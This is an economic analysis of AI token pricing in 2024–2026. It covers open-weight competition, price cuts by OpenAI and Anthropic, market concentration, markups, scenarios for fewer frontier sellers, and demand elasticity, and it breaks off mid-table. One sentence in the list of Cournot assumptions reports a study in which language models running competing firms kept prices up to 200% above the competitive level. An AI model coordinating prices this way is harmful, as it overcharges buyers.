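In May 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. Within weeks, Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model by 97%, to half a yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. ByteDance and Tencent also cut their prices. DeepSeek helped start the price war, but matching its price didn't require anyone to charge nothing. Most of the companies that followed were large cloud or internet businesses, which could afford to lose money on tokens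 to win customers for other services.

In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and o1 cost $15. Eleven days later, OpenAI released o3-mini at $1.10, 63% less than the small reasoning model it replaced. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so R1 didn't prompt the release, though it may have influenced the price. OpenAI kept o1 at $15, about 27 times R1's price, which shows that a closed model can remain far more expensive than a close open-weight rival.

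The price cuts of 2026 began in July. 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, describes the sequence of events. Early in the month, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that beat the best American models on some benchmarks. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5, which performed about as well as Claude Fable 5 on coding and office work at half the price. Google released three models and said that the strongest, Gemini 3.6 Flash, cost less per task than Kimi K3. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It also cut the price of the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and kept the price of its flagship, Sol, the same.

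OpenAI's price cuts fit the view that open-weight models cap prices, since the company made the largest cut to the model with the most substitutes and left the price of the model with the fewest unchanged. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Roytburg. 财新网's *OpenAI宣布GPT-5.6部分模型最高降价80% 挑战国产模型价格生态位* (2026) presented the cut as a challenge to Chinese models' hold on the low end of the market.

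Lower costs explain part of the price cuts. 江 (2026), in *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*, notes that a day earlier OpenAI had announced a 20% reduction in serving costs and at least 15% faster token generation. If the two gains were separate and both applied to Luna, its serving cost would have fallen about 30%. That could cover Terra's price cut but only about a fifth of Luna's, measured in logs. OpenAI must have accepted a smaller margin on Luna or found savings that it didn't announce.

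Competition from closed models is another explanation for Luna's price cut, and its effect is hard to separate from that of open-weight models. On a chart OpenAI published with the cut, Luna scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index at about 5 cents per task. Models with similar scores cost more, including the closed models Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash and the open-weight GLM-5.2 Max. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap but scored only about 44. OpenAI would have had reason to cut Luna's price even if Google and Anthropic had been its only competitors. Open-weight models probably made the cut larger, but the public evidence can't show by how much.

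Anthropic's August cuts are even harder to attribute to open-weight models. Ramp's economist told Roytburg that customers were moving to closed mid-tier models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Anthropic had also kept much of its premium in July, when Vercel found that Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers.

From late August, prices of closed models mostly held or rose. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the listed prices of 421 paid models every day from August 22 to November 19 and counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. None of Anthropic's 22 models changed price. Google doubled the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash, and OpenAI doubled Sol from $2 to $4 per million input tokens on October 15. Sol had launched at $5, so OpenAI seems to have cut its price sharply in August and then reversed about two thirds of the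 cut. OpenAI raised the price while the open-weight share of tokens was rising quickly, which suggests that open-weight models only loosely limited what it could charge for Sol.

The steepest cuts of the autumn were on open-weight models. The price of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fell from $1.40 to $0.07 per million input tokens. Kimi K3 was listed at up to $3.00 during the period and ended at $0.19. Roytburg describes a price war among DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

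Even so, the listings don't show a general decline. Cuts only slightly outnumbered rises (387 to 345), and 41% of all changes returned a model to an earlier price, possibly because OpenRouter's listing moved between hosts. Of the 61 models that ended the period at a different price, 38 had become more expensive. Someone who checked the price on a single day could mistake a temporary offer for a trend.

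### Who pays for free models

Hosts can compete only on models that someone else has paid to train. A developer that releases weights usually earns nothing when another firm hosts the model, and low prices limit what it can earn by hosting the model itself. In early November, tokens used by agents on OpenRouter cost an average of 12 cents per million. At that price, all 3.13 quadrillion tokens OpenRouter handled during the year would bring in about $376 million, roughly what OpenAI spent on research every four days in early 2026. The open-weight market is much larger than OpenRouter, but hosts keep most of the revenue.

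Developers therefore need other reasons to release weights. Alibaba sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells chips, and both gain when more people run models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work. Smaller developers such as Moonshot depend on investors and on selling access to their own models. Releasing weights helps them become known abroad and reach customers who would never send data to a Chinese company's servers. A developer whose model trails the leaders also loses little revenue by releasing the weights, because few customers would have paid a high price for the model.

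That last reason weakens as the lag shrinks, because a developer whose model matches the best closed ones could charge a premium for it and so has more to lose by giving it away. There may already be signs of this. Overfeed.news classes Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Prime as closed, and in November it cost $1.68 per million input tokens, against $0.07 for the open-weight GLM 5.3. In September, Mozilla had a separate category for models whose developers had promised weights but not yet released them.

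Other evidence suggests that developers will keep releasing open-weight models. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights during the summer, and that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open-weight models and 10 of closed models on OpenRouter in December 2025, so no single company's decision would end the supply.

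However, most of those 75 developers don't build models near the frontier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, and that DeepSeek's models took the top two places. A policy change by a few Chinese developers, or by their government, would matter far more than one would expect from the number of developers. Hosts couldn't easily make up for lost releases. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the full training-data information needed to meet the standard definition of open source.

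If the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing models, the published weights would remain available, so prices for today's capabilities would stay low. But the lag behind closed models would grow by a month every month, reaching about 16 months after a year. At the current pace, closed models could then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open-weight models. A forecaster can model this by keeping the open-weight price cap on existing capabilities and removing it from any capability that appears after the last release.

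## Forecasting prices if fewer firms supply the best models

If open-weight developers stopped keeping up, the price of the best models would depend on how many closed developers remained and how hard they competed. A forecaster can estimate the effect by measuring how concentrated the market is, estimating the markup that this concentration allows, and comparing that markup with how fast costs are falling.

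### What concentrates the frontier and what spreads it out

Research and training costs favor large sellers because a developer pays them once, however many customers it serves. OpenAI's research spending in early 2026 ran at about $34 billion a year. Developers seem to pass on part of these costs. Du found that, across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher inference price, though the sample is too small to give the figure much weight.

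Developers also need chips, and few firms make them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that one firm sells about 86% of AI accelerators, three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging. When one of these suppliers raises its price, the cost of a token rises in proportion to that input's share of the cost, so if accelerators make up half of it, a 20% rise in their price adds 10%. A shortage can hurt a new developer more than a price rise, because the developer may have to wait for chips behind rivals with multi-year contracts.

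Leading firms also have an advantage in hiring and data, because skilled researchers want large computing budgets and popular products generate more training data. Meta offers a discount of more than 90% to customers who share their data, which suggests that it values this data highly. A strong model can also lower its developer's costs. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote much of the software that serves its models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%.

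Other factors let more firms compete. Better model design can make up for a smaller budget. Du puts the training cost of GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, and attributes the gap to architecture because American and Chinese developers paid similar prices for computing. Developers can also train on the output of a rival's model, and Willison notes that some buyers of resold tokens collect data for this purpose.

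Customers are willing to try newcomers, too. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed three model releases on OpenRouter and found that each model gained most of its early usage within weeks. Popular apps used several developers' models at once. According to Du, DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market in 18 months.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the sellers' squared percentage market shares. A single seller gives 10,000 and four equal sellers give 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

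| Measure | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Market shares, first quarter of 2026 (Du) | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026, if sellers other than Anthropic and OpenAI took in $10 billion | At least 2,840 | At most 3.5 |

The revenue row is a rough calculation from Anthropic's $17 billion, OpenAI's roughly $10 billion, and an assumed $10 billion for other sellers, which don't report comparable figures. Those other sellers would need nearly $20 billion a quarter, spread among many firms, to bring the index below 1,800. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue also mixes consumer subscriptions with business use, which are partly separate markets.

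Measuring the market by tokens makes it look more competitive than measuring it by revenue, because a cheap open-weight token counts as much as an expensive closed one. The token measure is reasonable for forecasting what most buyers will pay, but revenue is better for forecasting the frontier price. Neither measure isolates the few models that a buyer with a very hard task would consider.

Concentration has fallen. In Du's data the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The four largest firms still held 81%. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but that label relies on the agencies' old threshold of 2,500.

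Akimitsu's index of concentration by country, rather than by firm, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, but one government's decision could remove several sellers at once, a risk that a firm-level index doesn't measure.

### From the number of firms to a markup

The standard way to predict prices from market concentration is the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell and the market sets the price. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price of that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells. This loss is larger for a firm with a larger market share, so larger firms limit their sales more.

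With N equal firms and a price elasticity of demand e, the balance between gain and loss gives:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ (N × e)

price ÷ marginal cost = (N × e) ÷ (N × e − 1)

At an elasticity of 1.5, four firms would earn a margin of 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, and charge 1.2 times marginal cost. The table gives the ratio of price to marginal cost for other cases.

| Elasticity | Four firms | Two firms | One firm |
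|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.29 | 1.83 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 | No limit |

The formula breaks down for a single seller as the elasticity approaches 1. At exactly 1, buyers spend the same total whatever the price, so a monopolist can always earn more by selling less at a higher price. Just above 1, small errors in the elasticity change the result a lot. An elasticity of 1.2 gives a markup of 6, and 1.1 gives 11. In practice, demand becomes more elastic as the price rises, because buyers go back to an older model or pay a person to do the work. The cost of that alternative is a better estimate of a monopolist's maximum price than the formula gives when the elasticity is near 1. Governments may also regulate the price, as they did with electricity and telephone monopolies.

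When firms differ in size, their average margin, weighted by sales, equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the price elasticity of demand. With an HHI of 2,840 and an elasticity of 1.5, the average margin is 19%. Anthropic's margin over serving costs was 85% in the first half of 2026, so the formula leaves out something that has a large effect on margins.

Part of the gap comes from accounting. When chips are scarce, the true cost of serving a customer includes whatever else the seller could have done with the chips, such as training. The rest probably comes from the model's assumptions:

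- **Identical products.** Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from the previous Sonnet and had no obvious effect on rivals. It cost more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower on a coding benchmark, and still drew more use. A seller whose customers see its product as different can charge more than its market share implies.

- **Competition through quantity.** If firms sold identical tokens, had spare chips and competed on price, two of them would be enough to push the price down to cost.

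- **No coordination.** Four firms that coordinated perfectly would charge the monopoly price, 2.5 times what they would charge as rivals. They might not need an explicit agreement. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models run competing firms in a simulated market, and the models sustained prices up to 200% above the competitive equilibrium.

- **A fixed number of firms.** Sellers enter when margins are high and leave when they can't cover their research costs.

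The formula can also estimate how many firms a market can support. Each firm's gross profit is the market's total revenue divided by N² × e. If each firm spends $34 billion a year on research and the elasticity, e, is 1.5, two firms need a market of $204 billion a year to break even, and four need $816 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Unless the market keeps growing quickly or margins stay well above the formula's, some developers will have to spend less or leave.

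### How long falling costs take to cancel a markup

A markup raises the price once, while costs keep falling. The time it takes for costs to cancel the increase is:

months = 12 × ln(new markup ÷ old markup) ÷ yearly fall in log cost

The next table uses an elasticity of 1.5 and two measured rates of price decline, Roodman and Bye's 13-fold a year (2.56 in logs) and Zhu's 0.51 a year in logs.

| Change in the market | Price increase | Months to cancel at 13-fold a year | Months to cancel at 0.51 a year |
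|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms become two | 1.25 times | 1 | 5 |
| Four firms become one | 2.5 times | 4 | 22 |
| Price at cost becomes a monopoly price | 3 times | 5 | 26 |

If prices fall at the fast rate, even a monopoly delays buyers only slightly, but at the slow rate it delays them by about two years. The forecast therefore depends more on which rate is used than on whether two or four firms supply the best models. The 13-fold rate suits a buyer with a fixed task who will switch to whichever model is cheapest. Zhu's rate suits a buyer who chooses from the whole price list, and that decline can stall, as it did in the first half of 2026.

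After 26 months the monopoly price is back to its level before the increase, but it is still three times what competing sellers would charge by then. A monopolist might also have less reason to keep cutting costs.

Both rates measure prices, so part of the fall may come from shrinking margins. If markups fell from 3 to 1.5 over three years while prices fell at Zhu's rate, the shrinking markup would account for 0.23 of the annual fall of 0.51 in the natural log of price, leaving 0.28 for falling costs. Falling costs would then take 47 months, instead of 26, to offset a threefold markup. At the 13-fold rate, the same correction adds only about two weeks.

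Some evidence suggests that margins did shrink. Du concludes from the price gap between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's far more expensive o1 that most of the premium on reasoning models reflected market power. Zhu warns that posted prices may be far from cost because some sellers subsidize them. A forecaster who expects fewer sellers should first remove any shrinkage in margins from the past trend. Otherwise, the forecaster would be assuming both that competition continues and that it disappears.

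### What happened to flagship prices in 2026

Flagship prices rose sharply in the spring and fell a little in the autumn, which gives a small test of sellers' pricing power.

In April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to its *GPT-5.5* page. These rates were double those of GPT-5.4, but bills less than doubled. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reports, from OpenRouter's usage logs, that the new model's responses were 19% to 34% shorter for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens and 52% longer for prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

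The price of roughly GPT-5.5's ability then fell by 80% for input and 83% for output in six months. In June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Terra, which it described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. It cut Terra's price in July and released the stronger GPT-6.1 Terra in October at $1 for input and $5 for output. Over the same six months, the price of OpenAI's best model rose to $10 for input and $50 for output with GPT-6 Astra, double GPT-5.5's input price and two thirds more than its output price.

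Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a better test, because for a few weeks it had no close rival. It launched in June at $10 and $50, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* calculates that buyers got a 5.7% higher score on Artificial Analysis's index for the extra money. Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its subscriptions and sell it only at metered rates, citing limited computing capacity. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, Anthropic postponed the change and soon dropped it for plans costing $100 a month or more, which Willison attributes mainly to the competition.

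In the same month, Anthropic launched the cheaper Opus 5, a response to price pressure from Sol and Chinese rivals according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. Anthropic's time alone at the frontier had lasted about a month.

According to Roytburg, the effective price businesses paid per token was nearly twice as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI for most of 2026. Ramp's economist told her that this probably reflected some pricing power but that the edge was "wearing down." The ratio rose from about 1.5 to 1.9 during August because OpenAI's effective price fell faster, but Anthropic lost share as OpenAI won a growing part of the tokens by charging less. The ratio also overstates pricing power if Anthropic's customers choose larger models.

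In November, Anthropic cut its flagship rates by 20% with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI matched the cut about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates in the table come from the June and October versions of Anthropic's *Pricing* page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price list. The last column shows the price of a coding-agent call with 40,000 fresh input tokens, 160,000 cached tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

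| Model | Launched in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $1.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $1.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $0.78 |

The call became 29% cheaper on Anthropic's models and 26% cheaper on OpenAI's, assuming the same number of tokens. Competition had lowered the price of cached input first. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's base price the same as its predecessor's but cut its cached rate by 75%.

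Identical list prices are consistent with either intense competition or sellers following each other to avoid a price war. The cuts make coordination at a high price less likely, since OpenAI cut prices only about two months after GPT-6 Astra launched. But matching can also discourage cuts, because a seller who expects rivals to match within a week has little to gain from cutting first.

For a test like this, prices and dates should come from the developers' own pages. Roytburg dates Fable 5's launch to March, which is three months too early. Launch prices can also be temporary. Google offered its Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon models at $2 for input and $10 for output, and announced that both rates would double on December 1. Using the launch price as a baseline would have made this scheduled increase look like growing market power.

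### Three paths

The three paths below follow a new capability from the day a developer first has it. They assume that a task initially costs $1.00 to serve, that serving costs fall threefold a year (about the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms), and that the elasticity is 1.5.

In the *many rivals* scenario, four closed developers sell the capability at first. Open-weight hosts match it after four months, and the market then has the equivalent of eight equal firms. In the *closed duopoly*, two developers sell the capability, and open-weight models take 18 months to catch up. In the *withheld frontier* scenario, one developer uses the capability itself and sells it only to approved customers, at the monopoly price. Everyone else waits 18 months for an open-weight version.

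| Months | Serving cost | Many rivals | Closed duopoly | Withheld, approved customers | Withheld, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.50 | $3.00 | Not on sale |
| 6 | $0.58 | $0.63 | $0.87 | $1.73 | Not on sale |
| 12 | $0.33 | $0.36 | $0.50 | $1.00 | Not on sale |
| 18 | $0.19 | $0.21 | $0.21 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| 24 | $0.11 | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.12 |

On these assumptions, buyers pay 38% more after a year with two sellers than with many, though the price still falls by two thirds. If the two sellers could keep an 85% margin, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, the task would cost much more, at $2.22 after a year. The price would then fall by 84% when open-weight models arrived, similar to OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna.

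The frontier price is harder to forecast. Du found that a steady yearly decline explained only 3% of the variation in flagship models' prices. Developers often spend their cost savings on building larger models, so the next table holds the cost of serving the best model constant and varies only the markup. The starting range is $4 to $8 per million input tokens, because Opus 5.5 costs $4 and outscored the more expensive Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index.

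| Path | Frontier input price a year from now |
|---|---|
| Many rivals | $4 to $8 |
| Closed duopoly | $5 to $10 |
| Withheld frontier | $4 to $8 for the best model on public sale, $10 to $20 for approved customers |

#### Many rivals

This path best describes late 2026. In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. The two most expensive of those three cost five times as much as K3.1 Pro.

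Companies can't always compete freely to host an open-weight model. Moonshot's license for the earlier Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement. At release, most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same price as Moonshot. K3's price still fell steeply during the autumn, but a stricter license could leave an open-weight model with few sellers.

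#### A closed duopoly

A duopoly would require both that open-weight developers fall 18 months behind and that Google, Meta and xAI stop competing at the top. The lag can't grow quickly. Even if open-weight releases stopped in December 2026 with a lag of four months, it would not reach 18 months until February 2028. A forecast for 2027 should therefore raise the markup only gradually.

#### A withheld frontier

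The supply of the best models has already narrowed for short periods. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on July 1. Two weeks into the withdrawal, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The public got access in July.

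If Fable 5 was one of the withdrawn models, as the timing suggests, the best models left on public sale were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both at $5 for input. The measured frontier price would then have halved, even though buyers who needed Fable's ability couldn't get it at any price. A forecaster should record a withdrawn model as unavailable instead of dropping it from the data.

Access limits aimed at specific risks have lasted longer. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Approved customers haven't always paid more. Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts both at less than half the price of the earlier, restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI charges $20 for input and $100 for output on GPT-6 Cyber, twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra, but its life-sciences model costs the same as Astra.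 So far, restricted models have cost from the same to somewhat more than twice as much as their public counterparts, less than the threefold markup in the table.

Developers could also keep models for themselves. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. Neither company has adopted such a policy, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

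An internal model has no price, but it can affect other prices. It uses chips that could have served customers, and it can help its developer cut costs faster than rivals. The developer could also sell finished software or research instead of access to the model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a related problem in which a dominant supplier favors its own products by giving competing applications worse access terms. Token prices could stay flat while those applications became slower or less reliable, so a forecaster should also track rate limits and waiting times.

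Withholding a model works only while no other developer can match it. If open-weight developers lag by four months, one of them would soon release an equivalent to the public, unless governments restricted those releases too.

### Separate prices for separate customers

A seller with some market power rarely has to charge every customer the same price. In the earlier example, a bank will pay up to $4.50 per million tokens for a closed model, and a startup will pay up to $0.60 and uses three times as many tokens. For every million tokens the bank uses, the seller earns $4.10 if it charges a single price of $4.50, and $4.70 if it charges each customer its maximum.

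The average price per token falls 65%, from $4.50 to $1.58, although the bank pays the same as before. The effective price can therefore fall while market power holds steady or even grows.

AI companies charge customers different prices in several ways. OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra runs from $5 per million input tokens for work that can wait to $60 for the fastest service. Faster service costs more to provide because it needs smaller batches, which explains part of the twelvefold range. On some models, customers who accept a two-hour wait pay 30% less, and those who accept eight hours pay 40% less. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and OpenAI's enterprise rates depend on the discount in each customer's contract.

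Private discounts may matter more than public prices. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. Buyers that large can bargain or cut back, as they did in August, when their spending per employee fell nearly 10%. If the number of sellers dropped, discounts would probably shrink before list prices rose, so the increase would show up first in data on what businesses pay.

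### Paying for results

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like enterprise customers to pay only for completed work. Such a contract changes who gains from falling costs. Suppose an agent processes insurance claims that would each take $15 of an employee's time. Each attempt costs the seller $0.60 and succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed claim costs the seller $0.75 on average. The seller charges $5 per completed claim.

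| | Now | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost per completed claim | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Fee | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Seller's margin | 85% | 95% |

With token billing, the customer pays for failed attempts and benefits when token prices fall, while with a fixed fee, the seller pays for failures and keeps any savings until the contract ends. The fee falls only if the customer can switch to another seller. A rival that bought the same model at twice the model's serving cost could complete a claim for $1.50 today, plus the cost of software and checking. If no rival could get a comparable model, the fee could be as high as the $15 it costs to have an employee complete the claim.

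The effective price also depends on what counts as a completed task. A seller could keep the fee at $5 but stop handling complicated claims, leaving the customer to pay employees for the hardest work. To compare such contracts over time, a forecaster needs the fee, the share of tasks the agent completes, and the cost of handling the rest.

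## Estimating how much more AI is used when prices fall

The markup calculations assumed a price elasticity of demand of 1.5. Elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent, and it also links a price forecast to a forecast of use. For large price changes, the usual formula is:

new quantity ÷ old quantity = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

The table applies it to a price that halves and to one that falls 13-fold, Roodman and Bye's average for one year.

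| Elasticity | Tokens if the price halves | Spending if the price halves | Tokens if the price falls 13-fold | Spending if the price falls 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 3.6 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | No change | 13 times | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 47 times | 3.6 times |

Use rises in every row, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Economists call that case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption rose sharply after Watt's steam engine cut the coal needed for a task.

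Jevons wrote about the use of a resource, which for AI is chips. Spending and chip use move together only if prices track costs. Suppose a seller halves its price because each token now needs half the computing. Chip use then rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If the seller instead accepts a thinner margin, each token needs as much computing as before, and chip use rises at any elasticity above zero. Forecasters of data center demand therefore need to know why the price fell.

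People can also mistake a price for spending. In June, an article in Fortune (2026) used the paradox to explain rising AI bills and cited Silicon Data's index to report that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Phillips describes that index as an average price per million tokens, so its doubling meant that buyers were paying twice as much per token on average.

### One seller's customers and the whole market

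A single seller faces a higher elasticity than the market does, because it can win customers from rivals. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens of the same model at the same price. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 112 million, while the other's sales fall to 90 million. The first host's elasticity is about 1.1. Total sales rise by only 1% while the average price falls by more than 5%, so the market's elasticity is about 0.2.

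The best published estimate comes from this kind of competition. Demirer and colleagues used daily data on hosts of open-weight models on OpenRouter, with 32,539 observations, and fitted this equation:

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ log(speed) + β₃ log(delay) + β₄ log(context length) + fixed effects

The coefficient β₁ equals minus the elasticity. Fixed effects are separate constants for each model, host or date, which account for differences that the other variables don't measure. The estimate depends heavily on which fixed effects the equation includes.

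| Fixed effects | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each host of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. The last estimate compares hosts of the same model on the same day, adjusts for each host's usual popularity, and implies that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. The 95% interval for this elasticity is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so even this estimate doesn't establish whether the elasticity is above 1.

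Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market's short-run elasticity must be well below 1.11, which would rule out a short-run Jevons effect. The reasoning is sound, but 1.11 is surprisingly low for hosts selling the same model. Buyers may not notice small daily price changes, or may have set their software to use a particular host. Either would make the estimate a poor guide to the effect of a large, lasting price cut. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts for many customers, partly by price, so its algorithm accounts for some of the measured response.

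The method also misses new uses of AI. If every host of a model halves its price and developers respond by building new products, token use rises at all the hosts together, and the fixed effects for each model on each date remove that rise from the estimate. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the long-run response could be much larger, since firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI.

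Their case studies of new models give weak evidence that a launch can increase total use. New versions of Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older ones, but Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash took little use from other models, and total use rose roughly in line with Flash's own. Each study covers only about 20 days on either side of a launch, so some other event could have caused the rise.

### The GPT-5.6 sale

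In a larger experiment, OpenRouter sold two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price from July 27 to August 14, 2026. OpenAI also cut its list prices three days into the sale, so for most of the sale customers paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than at launch. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the sale with average daily use in the 19 days before it.

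| Model | Price cut from July 30 | Tokens | Spending, roughly | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Sol (no discount) | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | |

Spending on both discounted models rose, but this may not be a Jevons effect. The models had launched only on July 9, so the comparison period covers their first weeks on sale, when use would probably have been growing anyway. The elasticities also include use by every customer who switched from another model.

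OpenRouter reports that the two models' share of its tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and that about three quarters of the gain came from other developers' models. This doesn't prove that customers switched. Because shares add up to 100%, other models would lose share even if every new Luna token came from a new use.

To separate switching from new demand, a forecaster needs the growth in total tokens. OpenRouter's post doesn't give that figure, but its other figures imply it. OpenAI's share rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1% to 12.4%, while its tokens "nearly doubled," so total use grew by about 10%. For every 100 tokens customers used before the sale, they used about 110 during it. Use of Terra and Luna rose from 0.7 to 8.6 tokens, and use of all other models rose from 99.3 to 101.4.

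How many of the extra eight tokens were new depends on how much use would have grown without the sale.

| Growth without the sale | Tokens taken from other models | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 8 | 0 |

OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 27 trillion tokens in March to 210 trillion in late November, or about 6% a week. At that pace, use would have grown about 17% between the middle of the comparison period and the middle of the sale, but it grew only 10%. The sale therefore seems to have shifted use between models without adding much. However, the weekly growth rate is a rough estimate, and traffic may have been growing more slowly in the summer.

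Some of the apparently new usage may also have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere. The offer was half off OpenAI's list prices, so a company that normally bought directly from OpenAI could save money by buying through OpenRouter.

When the sale ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the sale kept using them, and 18% used them at least as much as before. OpenRouter said the later volume was high "mostly thanks to a few whales," meaning very large customers. A few companies starting big projects can therefore outweigh the response of thousands of others to a price change, and six days is too short to tell whether those projects will last.

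The results may not apply to most buyers, who switch less readily than OpenRouter's customers. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes research on 380 trillion OpenRouter tokens, which it reports as about 2% of monthly global use.

### More tokens for the same money

In Ramp's data on business spending, businesses used more tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026, while their total spending on tokens stayed flat. Flat spending with falling prices implies an elasticity of exactly 1 only if prices were the sole reason that use changed.

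Suppose the average price fell 30% over the two months while spending stayed flat. Token use then rose 43%. The elasticity is the part of that rise caused by the price cut, divided by the price cut, with both measured in logs.

| Change in tokens if prices had stayed the same | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
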